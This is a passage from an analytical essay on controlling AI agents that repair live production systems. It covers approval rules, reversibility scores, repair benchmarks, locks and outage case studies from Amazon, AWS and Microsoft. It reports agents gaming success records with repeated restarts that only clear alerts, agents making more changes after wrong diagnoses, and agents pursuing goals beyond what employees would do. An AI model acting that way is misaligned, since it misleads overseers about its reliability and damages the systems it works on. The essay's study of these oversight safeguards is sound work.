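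Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of action they consistently approve. This advice has the same problem, because consistent approval may mean either that the agent is reliable or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Basing the decision on how the approved repairs turned out would be safer.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the volume of code at Google to grow by four to ten times, and they argue that reviewing it line by line leads to fatigue and "rubber-stamping". They offer no data for this. They propose that people review designs and policies instead, and leave individual changes to automated checks.

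The evidence on formal approvals comes from the DevOps research programme DORA (unrelated to the EU law of that name), a long-running series of surveys of software teams. Its 2019 report found that organisations requiring approval from an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers in delivering software. It found no evidence that these approvals reduced the share of changes that failed.

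This is a correlation, and an organisation with a history of bad outages may add approvals because of them. The survey also covered ordinary changes made by people, years before companies had agents that repair production. Still, the correlation is a reason to doubt that senior approval adds much safety. The programme recommends review by colleagues who know the work, which in an outage would mean asking someone who knows the checkout service before asking a vice-president.

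A company could measure r for itself. It could run incident drills on a test copy of its systems, include some repairs that its engineers know to be harmful, and count how many of those the reviewers refuse. It should also count the good repairs they refuse, since a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

### Amazon's March 2026 outages

Amazon's online shop had several outages in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that this outage caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, and that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to it. On 5 March, the shop lost another 6.3 million orders. According to NDTV's summary of the Business Insider report, someone had deployed a change to production without going through the formal documentation and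 approval process.

In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reported for Fortune that the second outage left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon blamed a software deployment at the time. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week.

The role of AI in these outages is disputed. Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times, which had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted this reference before the meeting. CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, acknowledged that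 the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI.

Amazon published a correction on 11 March, according to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that AWS was not affected and that the meeting was routine.

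Amazon also describes the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user's error to spread further than it should have. This explanation is only partly convincing. Better limits would have reduced the damage whoever made the mistake, but by Amazon's account the engineer was acting on an AI tool's advice. Amazon does not date the incident, but it is probably the 2 March outage, since that is the one in which Business Insider reported that Q played a role.

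The incident shows how a mistake can reach production even when a person stands between it and an AI tool. The tool changed nothing itself, so this was closer to Google's L1, where a person both approves and executes the repair, and the engineer still did not catch the mistake. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, particularly since nobody has published how the advice looked or what the engineer could have checked it against.

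Treadwell responded with a 90-day "code safety reset", which he said would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. Business Insider reported that it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Before changing one of them, an engineer had to get two people to review the work and use an internal tool to document the change and get it approved. An automated system also checked changes against Amazon's central reliability rules. Amazon had similarly made peer review mandatory for production access after the Kiro outage at AWS.

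Reports differ on whether Amazon also introduced special rules for AI. The Financial Times said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) and to Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). The denial is consistent with Business Insider's description of the reset, in which the two-reviewer rule applied to a set of important systems regardless of how the engineer had produced the change.

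Most of this friction affects ordinary changes, such as new features. Releasing a feature a day late does far less harm than a day-long checkout outage, so c is small and even a mediocre reviewer can be worth waiting for. The rule would also have applied to the change of 5 March, but that change had already bypassed one approval process, and a second would help only if engineers could not bypass it too.

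Two reviewers are also better than one if they make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the harmful changes, together they catch 75%. In the invented outage above, that would justify a six-minute wait, provided they reviewed the repair at the same time. But two engineers who consult the same outdated wiki are likely to miss the same problem, so the second adds little. Amazon's reset should have ended around June 2026, and there seems to be no public account of whether it reduced the number of outages.

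## Changes an agent may make without asking

For some repairs, waiting for a reviewer does more harm than the review is likely to prevent. A company can approve such a repair in advance, as a standard change, and let the agent make it when needed. Because the agent decides when to act, the approval needs limits that protect the system if the agent acts at the wrong time.

### Conditions for advance approval

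At the retailer, one candidate is restoring the previous checkout settings. The entry in the list of standard changes might read:

- Action: replace the current checkout settings with the version saved before them.
- Target: the live checkout service and no other.
- Rollback: reapply the replaced version. An engineer last tested this on 2 November.
- Rate limit: once per incident and at most twice a day.
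- Record: 80 repairs with human approval, none of them harmful.

The fixed action stops the agent from improvising commands, and the named target limits where it can make a mistake. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes similar limits for agents that repair network equipment at a large cloud provider. Each agent can work only on certain data centres or types of device, and a cap limits how many devices agents can affect at once. Before an agent takes a device out of service, the system checks that the rest of the network can carry the load.

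The rate limit matters most when a repair doesn't work. Without it, an agent that restores the settings and sees no improvement could repeat the change every few minutes all night. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require automated circuit breakers that cut off an agent stuck in a loop, and require every agent action to be easy to interrupt.

The agent needs a longer record of success if the company can accept less harm. In the invented outage used earlier, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful proposals is not worth the wait if fewer than 3.75% of proposals are harmful. If an agent makes 79 repairs without a harmful one, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.75%, provided the cases are independent. A retailer that needs this repair twice a month would take more than three years to collect 79 cases. Drills on a test copy would be quicker, but they are weaker evidence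 because the faults that engineers think to simulate may be easier than real ones. The record also becomes weaker evidence whenever the company changes the agent's model or the checkout software.

Malik's system adjusts agents' permissions automatically. It gives an agent more freedom in a category of incident if the agent meets set thresholds on several measures, including how often humans override it and how often the system has to undo its repairs. If the agent's failure rate in a category rises too far, the system withdraws some of that freedom. If failures rise across all categories, the system can limit every agent to giving advice. A company that relies on a committee to withdraw advance approvals might leave a failing agent's approvals in place until the next meeting.

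### Changes that are hard to undo

A tested rollback is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because restoring a system's earlier settings does not always restore its earlier state. A restart leaves settings and stored files alone but erases whatever the server held only in memory, such as unsaved shopping baskets or a half-finished payment. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 30 records of past recoveries to score five kinds of repair from 0 to 1 for how easily engineers can undo them. Restarts scored lowest, at 0.10, and configuration rollbacks highest, at 0.90.

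These scores are averages for a type of action. Restarting a checkout server that saves every basket to a database loses very little, while restarting one that keeps baskets in memory could lose hundreds of orders. A company therefore has to judge reversibility for each service separately.

A deletion is reversible only if the system delays it or keeps a copy. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to the deletion of storage volumes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system that rejects destructive actions or replaces them with recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. But someone must eventually clear the backup volume to free the space, and the deletion is then final. Restoring a database also doesn't recover orders that customers tried to place while it was missing.

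A software rollback can be easy to reverse and still do lasting damage. Suppose the retailer releases a version with a memory leak on Monday and a fix for a security flaw on Tuesday, and the checkout fails on Thursday. Going back to the previous week's version stops the leak but reopens the flaw. If someone steals customer data through it on Thursday night, reinstalling the security fix on Friday won't undo the theft. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the term for a proposed code change. They expect it to get worse as AI tools increase the number of changes between versions.

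One suggested alternative to a rollback is a feature flag, a switch that turns off one piece of new code and leaves the rest running. Feature flags suit advance approval because engineers can test the service with the switch on and off before any outage. Another suggestion is to have AI write and deploy a patch for the fault during the incident, but nobody can approve that patch in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

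Some effects are outside the company's systems. If a faulty repair sends 10,000 customers an email cancelling their orders, a rollback cannot unsend it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their undo mechanism does not fully cover such outside effects, or data held inside applications. A change is also easiest to undo immediately, before anything else depends on it, so a more realistic test would run the rollback after the changed system had handled an hour of traffic.

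### Dry runs and trial copies

The easiest way to check a repair before making it is a dry run. Where they can, the STRATUS agents use the dry-run option of Kubernetes' command-line tool, which finds errors in a command without changing anything. A dry run would catch a misspelled service name, but it would probably miss settings that are valid but wrong, because it doesn't run the software with them.

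Testing a repair in a copy of the system can catch more problems. In GuardedAct, Cai and colleagues' proposed method, a language model suggests repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting its traffic, limiting its requests or rolling back its configuration. Software then tries each suggestion in a simplified copy of the system, where stand-in programs replay the last five minutes of measurements, and tracks the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher.

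GuardedAct calculates the blast radius of a repair by adding up the harm to each service that may be affected:

B = Σ w·p

Here w is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. For example, if restarting the checkout service degrades the payments service (w = 0.8) for half the minute and the warehouse service (w = 0.2) for a quarter of it, the blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

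The method then combines this with the reversibility score r to decide whether a person must review the repair:

C = 1 − (B / B_max)·(1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs considered in the same incident. GuardedAct makes the repair if C is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a human. A restart with a blast radius half of B_max gets C = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so GuardedAct asks a human.

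Under this formula, B cannot exceed B_max, so C is never lower than r. A configuration rollback, with r = 0.90, always passes, however many services it harms in the simulation. The formula also compares the repairs only with one another, so if all of them are dangerous, GuardedAct may still make one of the less dangerous ones without asking. A fixed ceiling on blast radius would fix both problems.

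Cai and colleagues tested the method on a demonstration social network with 30 running components. They injected five kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each, so these results come from simulated faults:

| Method | Trials that recovered | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
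| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of action accounts for more than half of the reduction in harm, from 25.6% to 14.2%. This supports the first condition for advance approval, and the limit is easy to set, since a company only needs to write a list. Trying actions in the copy added about eight seconds per action.

The trial's contribution is harder to judge. Removing the trial reduced recovery most for memory leaks and faulty settings, by 10 to 12 percentage points. But GuardedAct also sent 35% of its actions to human reviewers, which the other methods didn't have, and the paper doesn't explain how the experiment represented those reviewers.

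Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a copy based on replayed measurements cannot reproduce everything that happens in production. The method also needs a complete map of the dependencies between services. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, GuardedAct may classify a repair to that service as safe and carry it out, leaving the real fault in place.

### Whether to act at all

A repair can waste time without fixing the fault, or do more damage than the fault itself. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore let their software choose whether to make a repair, ask a human, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

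The software described by Dai and colleagues scores each repair separately for its blast radius, how hard it is to undo and how uncertain its outcome is. The uncertainty score measures how far five separately trained predictors disagree. The software rejects a repair if any score is above its limit, so a good chance of success cannot make up for a high risk. In their example, two repairs are each about 70% likely to work. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25 (higher is easier to undo), while clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) scores 0.10 and 0.98.

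In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. A restart looked like the best match for the fault, and both a fixed runbook and another learning method chose it. But a restart could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. Dai and colleagues' software rejected it because its difficulty score of 0.59 exceeded the limit of 0.55. The software drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

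The full experiment used Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. Dai and colleagues injected 11 kinds of fault and recorded the outcome of each repair in an isolated copy, which gave them 8,320 decisions for training and testing. The software learned from the past decisions of a program acting as the operator. The fixed runbook resolved 76.1% of incidents and made a failed or harmful repair in 18.3%. The new method resolved 78.6%, including those it passed to a human, and reduced failed or harmful repairs to 11.2%.

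Most of that 39% reduction may come from the method acting less often than the runbook. The method escalated 36.5% of its decisions to a human, while the runbook escalated none, and the failure rate seems to count all decisions, including escalated ones. If so, about 17.6% of the repairs the method actually made were failed or harmful, almost the same as the runbook's rate.

Dai and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by setting five methods to escalate about 34% of decisions. Their own method had a failure rate of 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the others, so it seems better at choosing which cases to escalate. That rate was still above the operator's 10% limit on failed or harmful repairs in the main experiment. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not a formal guarantee.

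The method escalates less when engineers are busy. At 80% of full on-call load, it sent only 2.8% of cases to a human. This saves the engineers' time, but they are often busiest during a large outage, when a mistaken repair may do the most damage. Google's control service instead requires approval more often when production is in an abnormal state.

### Undoing failed repairs automatically

STRATUS has a rule that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. It measures the severity of a failure by adding up active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, with a weight for each. A repair then goes through these steps:

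1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity.
2. One agent carries out the repair, using at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is the same or lower, the repair stays.
4. If it is higher, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts the service. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes all the changes and severity returns to 15. Another repair raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps that repair.

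Chen and colleagues prove that severity never rises above its starting level in any state that the other agents can see. The proof excludes the states in the middle of a repair, which customers also experience. While severity is at 30, the shop is worse off than when the agent began. The limit of 20 commands only indirectly restricts how long this lasts, because a single command can take several minutes.

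The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS can enforce the first assumption among its own agents, but an engineer or another company's agent could still make a change during a repair. The second fails for the same reasons that make a change hard to undo. Also, if a repair deletes old customer records without triggering an alert, the severity measure doesn't rise and STRATUS keeps the repair.

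In tests on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that use simulated faults, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents that used the same models. Chen and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the undo mechanism, which lets an agent reverse the damage from a failed repair before trying another.

In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that STRATUS sometimes attempted repairs too early and damaged the system. They built a competing system, so they are not neutral, and they do not say how often this happened. If they are right, STRATUS's undo did not always work.

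AOI separates investigation from action to prevent early repairs. One agent plans but cannot interact with the system, another can only read from it, and a third can make changes but only with commands on an approved list. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed 7 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks and STRATUS completed 3. The benchmark's own simple agent completed 1.

That simple agent completed 10 of the 13 tasks when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. On these few tasks, the model mattered more than the safeguards. But the score measures only whether the repair worked, not whether the agent broke anything else.

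Yang and colleagues' best-known figure, a 66.3% success rate, covers all 86 tasks, most of which involve finding faults rather than repairing them. A task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The same setup solved 46.2% of repair tasks by that standard, but only 23.1% of individual repair attempts worked, and in production the failed attempts would be made on a live service.

### Success rates on newer tests

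The newest detailed results come from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark harder than AIOpsLab and ITBench. It tested each agent three times on each of 90 simulated failures in live test systems. It also repeated the tests with noise, meaning small unrelated disturbances that cleared up by themselves.

| Agent and model | Successful repairs | Successful repairs with noise | Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
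|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 34.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 21.7% |

The last column covers the tests without noise. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Several of the researchers also built STRATUS, which had the highest repair rate without noise. *Incident-Arena* also required repairs to last, and its best rate was lower, at 64.3%.

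Agents often repaired a system without understanding what was wrong with it. On 13 failures unlike those in older benchmarks, Claude Code repaired the system in 74.4% of noise-free runs, but it got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 28.2%. Clark and colleagues found that agents often matched a symptom to a familiar remedy, or kept trying until something worked. Repairing without a diagnosis is not necessarily bad during an outage, when engineers also restore service first and look for the cause later.

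Restarts can make the record of success that advance approval depends on unreliable. Clark and colleagues report that 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems can be "solved" by repeatedly restarting components, which clears the alert but leaves the fault in place. If a company counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, an agent can build an excellent record with restarts that only postpone the next failure. Counting a repair only if the same fault stays away for, say, a week would make the record more reliable, but the company would have to wait longer for the figures.

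Reports from production describe much better results than the benchmarks do. Malik writes that agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, and that they make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, with no effect on customers. Resolution times for these incidents fell from hours to minutes. Malik works on networking at Microsoft Azure, so this is an operator's account of its own system. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers cannot judge how reliable the percentages are. The system also attempts only the incidents that an intake agent selects, and this excludes many of the difficult cases that benchmarks include on purpose.

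Little independent evidence is available for comparison. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, covers practices such as checking agents' actions against the live system and keeping those actions reversible. It finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers think agents are already good enough to answer most alerts. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents now write most code, yet companies still wake people up to look after it. He wants agents to investigate every incident, repair what they can and call a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence ready. Tane has founded a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams not to adopt it.

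In the checkout example, the benefits are that the agent starts work at two in the morning without waiting for anyone and the engineer sleeps through the incidents it can handle. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a related arrangement, in which Claude is the first responder for failures in the software that builds and tests the company's code. In its opening example, about 44 tests had stopped running. A colleague messaged the on-call engineer, who asked Claude, and Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. In that case a person still responded first, and a missing test does less immediate harm than a failed checkout.

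Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, replied to Tane in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He agrees that agents will repair many failures successfully, but he worries about failures that are too complex for them. Tane assumes that the agent will then call a person. Hochstein expects that it may instead attempt a repair and make things worse, perhaps several times, before anyone joins. He can "even imagine the humans fighting the agents", which would still be making changes while the engineers dealt with the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs.

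Hochstein argues that a control system has to be complex to handle many kinds of failure, but that the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the unexpected behaviour of a complex control system contributed to the failures. He says AI agents are less predictable than human colleagues, and he expects more capable models to be even harder to predict. His example is the 2026 security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable employee would.

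Hochstein is making a prediction, not describing a past outage. The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can recognise a problem it doesn't understand. The SREGym results give some reason to doubt that it can. In one problem, a failing disk caused read errors. In every run that Clark and colleagues examined, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application, and neither proposed checking the disk. Agents also tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real one. But the benchmark gave them no way to call an engineer, so it cannot show how often they would have.

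STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. It therefore changed the system more often when it had misidentified the problem, which is close to what Hochstein fears. STRATUS tries to undo each attempt that makes things worse, but an agent without an undo mechanism would leave an engineer with several failed repairs to sort out.

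A company can reduce this risk by not relying on the agent alone to decide when to call someone. For example, the enforcement point could count failed repairs and, after the second, withdraw the agent's write permission and call the on-call engineer with a list of every change the agent made. This would keep the agent from making changes that conflict with the engineer's. It would also prevent some successful repairs, because agents in SREGym often succeeded after more than two attempts. If no engineer answers at night, the retailer might reasonably allow a third attempt at a change it knows how to undo.

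Even with such a limit, the engineer may be unable to repair the system when she takes over. If agents handle all routine incidents, she gets less practice and sees only the hardest failures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. That may be right for most incidents, but in the outage Hochstein describes, the agents have already failed and somebody needs those skills. Regular drills in which engineers take over from a failed agent would preserve some of them.

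## Automated changes that collide with work in progress

Agents and engineers can also damage each other's work when each change is reasonable on its own. Restarting a database is normally a routine repair, but it can leave data split between two places if an engineer is halfway through moving it. The restart will pass a check that covers only the change itself, because the problem is the timing.

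### A restart in the middle of a migration

Suppose that on a Tuesday in January, after the sales freeze has ended, the retailer's engineer starts a data migration. Her script moves six million orders from an old table in the orders database to a new one with a better layout. It works in batches, deletes each batch from the old table once the new table has it, and takes twenty minutes. When it finishes, she will switch the refunds desk's software to the new table. She expects checkout to be slow while the script runs, and her manager has accepted that, but nobody has told the operations agent about the migration.

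| Time | What the engineer knows | What the agent has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The migration has started, and the checkout will be slow until about 10:20. | Normal response times |
| 10:02 | The slowdown is about as bad as she expected. | An alert that the checkout is five times slower than usual |
| 10:03 | The script has moved 900,000 orders. | One connection is holding up all the others on the orders table. In past incidents, a restart cured this. |
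| 10:04 | The script has lost its connection, for no obvious reason. | The agent restarts the database. |
| 10:06 | She suspects the network and prepares to run the script again. | Response times are normal, so the agent records a successful repair. |

The agent correctly identified the migration's connection as the cause of the slowdown, and the restart ended it. But the agent had no information about why the connection was there. The engineer knew why the checkout was slow, but didn't know that the slowness would trigger a repair.

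The restart stopped the script with 1.2 million orders in the new table and 4.8 million in the old one. The refunds desk's software still reads the old table, so it can't find a fifth of the orders. No alert has fired, because the checkout is fast again. The restart also counts as a success in the agent's record, which the company may later use to justify letting the agent restart databases without asking.

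If the engineer runs the script again, the checkout slows down and the agent detects the same fault again. Without a limit on repeated restarts, the two could keep interrupting each other until one of them checked what the other was doing.

The damage depends partly on how she wrote the script. If she had moved all the orders in one transaction, which a database completes entirely or not at all, the restart would have cancelled the migration and left every order in the old table. But a transaction that large can hold up other users for longer, and the database may take many minutes to reverse it. Engineers therefore tend to move big tables in batches, ideally with a script that records its position and can resume from there. Even then, the refunds desk is missing orders until somebody resumes the script.

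Automated changes can also disrupt partial rollouts. Companies often install a new version on a few servers and watch them before continuing. An agent that compares the twelve checkout servers may find two with a different version and unusual memory use, and reinstall the old version on both. Similarly, if an engineer takes a server out of service to examine it, an agent looking for missing capacity may put it back. Google's rule that only the operations team may change the system addresses such collisions during an incident, but at 10:00 there was no incident and nobody was in command.

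### Declared work and expiring locks

The engineer could have declared the migration somewhere that software can read. A useful entry would name the orders database, the period from 10:00 to 10:30 and the expected effect, which is slow responses but no failed payments. The agent would check for entries before any restart, find this one and leave the migration alone.

This depends on engineers making the entries, which they are most likely to skip for small jobs. The change schedule may not show those jobs either, because it often leaves out standard changes. Even when there is an entry, the agent can miss a conflict. If the entry names only the orders database and the agent is about to restart the machine that the database runs on, a search for the machine's name won't find the entry.

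A declaration can also hide a real failure. If a disk starts to fail at 10:10 and the agent attributes every symptom to the migration until 10:30, it will ignore the disk for twenty minutes. The entry should therefore list the effects the engineer expects. Failed payments are not on the migration's list, so if payments start to fail, the agent has a reason to call the engineer.

A lock is stronger because it can stop an agent that never read the declaration. The script requests the exclusive right to change the orders database from a lock service, and the database's management interface rejects a restart from anyone without that right. If the interface doesn't check, the lock restrains only the people and programs that request it before making changes.

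Locks need to expire. If the script crashed at 10:03 while holding a permanent lock, nobody could repair the database until someone removed the lock by hand. The service might instead grant the lock for two minutes at a time and let the script renew it every thirty seconds. After a crash, the renewals stop and the lock becomes available within two minutes.

However, the lock service cannot distinguish a crashed script from a slow one. Suppose network congestion stalls the script for three minutes. The lock expires, the agent acquires it and starts work on the database, and then the script recovers and continues moving orders as if it still had the lock. A longer expiry period makes this rarer, but keeps everyone out for longer after a real crash.

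### Numbered tokens and second checks

Numbering the locks solves the problem of a script that resumes after losing its lock. Each time the service grants the lock, it issues a number, called a fencing token, that is one higher than the last. The holder must send this token with every change, and the database refuses any change whose token is lower than the highest it has received. If the script has token 33 and the agent then changes the database with token 34, the database will refuse the script's next batch.

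The database itself has to make this comparison, and many off-the-shelf systems can't. A database that can will still accept changes numbered 33 until one numbered 34 arrives. A more basic limit is that the number shows only who obtained the lock last. In this example, the database would refuse the engineer's migration and accept the agent's change, even though it is the agent that has misread the situation.

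The agent can also repeat its checks just before it acts. It decided on a restart at 10:03, so at 10:04 it could check again whether the checkout is still slow, whether the lock is free and whether anyone has declared work on the database. This would catch a migration that an engineer declared half a minute late.

Something can still change between the second check and the action. For a settings change, the company can close this gap by applying the change only if the version number is still the same as at the check, but a restart has no version to compare. Long actions leave a larger gap. If an agent takes six minutes to restart twelve servers in turn, a check before the first server is poor evidence about the twelfth, so the agent should check again before each one.

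### The DynamoDB failure of October 2025

A program that checked only at the start contributed to one of the largest cloud outages of 2025. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's review, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, attributes this to a collision between automated processes. These were conventional programs, not AI agents.

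They manage DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that converts a service's name into numerical addresses. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a new plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently of one another. Before it starts on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one applied before it. The failure then went as follows:

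1. One Enactor passed this check but met unusual delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of them and began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
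4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was in use, and so removed every address for the service.

This also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25 a.m. Retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are both sensible on their own.

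AWS's plans were already ordered, so numbered tokens would have suited them. If the DNS service had refused any plan older than the one it held, the delayed Enactor's update would have failed. This is an inference from AWS's description. In its review, AWS says only that it will fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

A lock that let only one Enactor work at a time might also have prevented the collision, but the lock service would have been another dependency that could fail. AWS designed the Enactor with few dependencies so that it could help the system recover in any situation.

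The same outage shows how expiring locks can fail together. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, managing programs hold a lease on each physical machine and renew it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the managing programs tried to renew leases across the region at once. There were so many attempts that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

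AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected managing programs. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after they had repaired the original fault, every machine had a lease again. A company that adds locks to protect work in progress should therefore test what happens when all the locks expire together.

### Google's check for concurrent actions

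Actus, the control service that Google places between its agents and production, searches for other actions in progress before it carries out a repair. Its risk assessment also takes into account whether a software release is under way, which helps when a rollout is only partly complete. Because Actus runs the search, agents don't have to look for declared work themselves and can't skip this step.

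Such a check can only find work that the service has a record of. At Google, this includes some work by people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an AI-assisted command-line tool that engineers can use, for example, to move traffic away from a group of servers, and these requests also pass through a central safety service. The white paper doesn't explain whether the search would find a script that an engineer runs directly against a database, or define what counts as a conflict. A rule that only blocks simultaneous actions on the same server would miss a restart of the orders database during work on the checkout, while a rule that covers every connected system could block most repairs in a large outage.

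At the retailer, a similar service would have stopped the 10:04 restart only if the engineer had started her migration through the service or declared the migration there.

The check also looks for actions that overlap in time, but changes made many hours apart can collide too if the earlier one has lasting effects.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, failed worldwide. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*, and disrupted hospitals, courts and government offices. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause, so the automation involved was again conventional.

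Users reach Exchange Online through gateways, servers that accept connections and pass them on. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, drawing on Microsoft's review, reports that a routing fault in the eastern United States made requests to Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, time out. At 01:07 UTC, software automatically moved Teams traffic to a gateway that Exchange Online also used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service at the time, while Microsoft deployed a software update. With 14% missing, each remaining server has about 16% more work than usual before any extra traffic arrives.

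Nothing failed for another 15 hours, until North American traffic reached its daily peak and the load exposed a defect Microsoft had introduced in July. Gateway servers stopped responding. Traffic management moved their users to the servers that still worked, which overloaded those as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. If traffic had stayed the same, each working server would have faced about five times its normal load.

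Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists planned maintenance, the shift of Teams traffic and peak demand as the conditions that triggered the defect. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, had earlier blamed the missing capacity on "an unrelated issue from the previous day" rather than maintenance, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. The difference matters for collisions because another program could look up planned maintenance, but a fault from the day before might not be on any schedule.

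Even with complete information, a concurrent-action check would probably have allowed the traffic shift. At 01:07 UTC it was evening in the eastern United States, far from the next day's peak. Refusing the shift would also have left Teams requests timing out. Microsoft's report says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

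Still, Microsoft could have treated the shift as unfinished while Teams remained on the shared gateway, and used software to compare the next day's expected peak with the capacity still in service. That might have prompted someone to move Teams back or return servers sooner. But because nobody knew about the defect, the comparison might also have shown plenty of spare capacity.

A company that can't foresee a collision can still limit how far the damage spreads. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the gateway's capacity was in separate units that should have contained the failure, but a fault that Lamanna did not describe prevented this. Microsoft now plans to make failure zones smaller, divide gateway capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to failures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled*.

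The recovery ran into a similar problem, because waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as engineers restored it. They had to update large blocks of servers together, in some cases more than half a region. iTnews adds that Microsoft's automated recovery was not built for such a widespread failure. If an agent had repaired the servers one at a time, each repair would have been correct but would still have failed.

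### What a pause does to a half-finished change

Google's "Red Button" can stop an agent that is making an outage worse, but the white paper doesn't describe the state an interrupted action leaves the system in.

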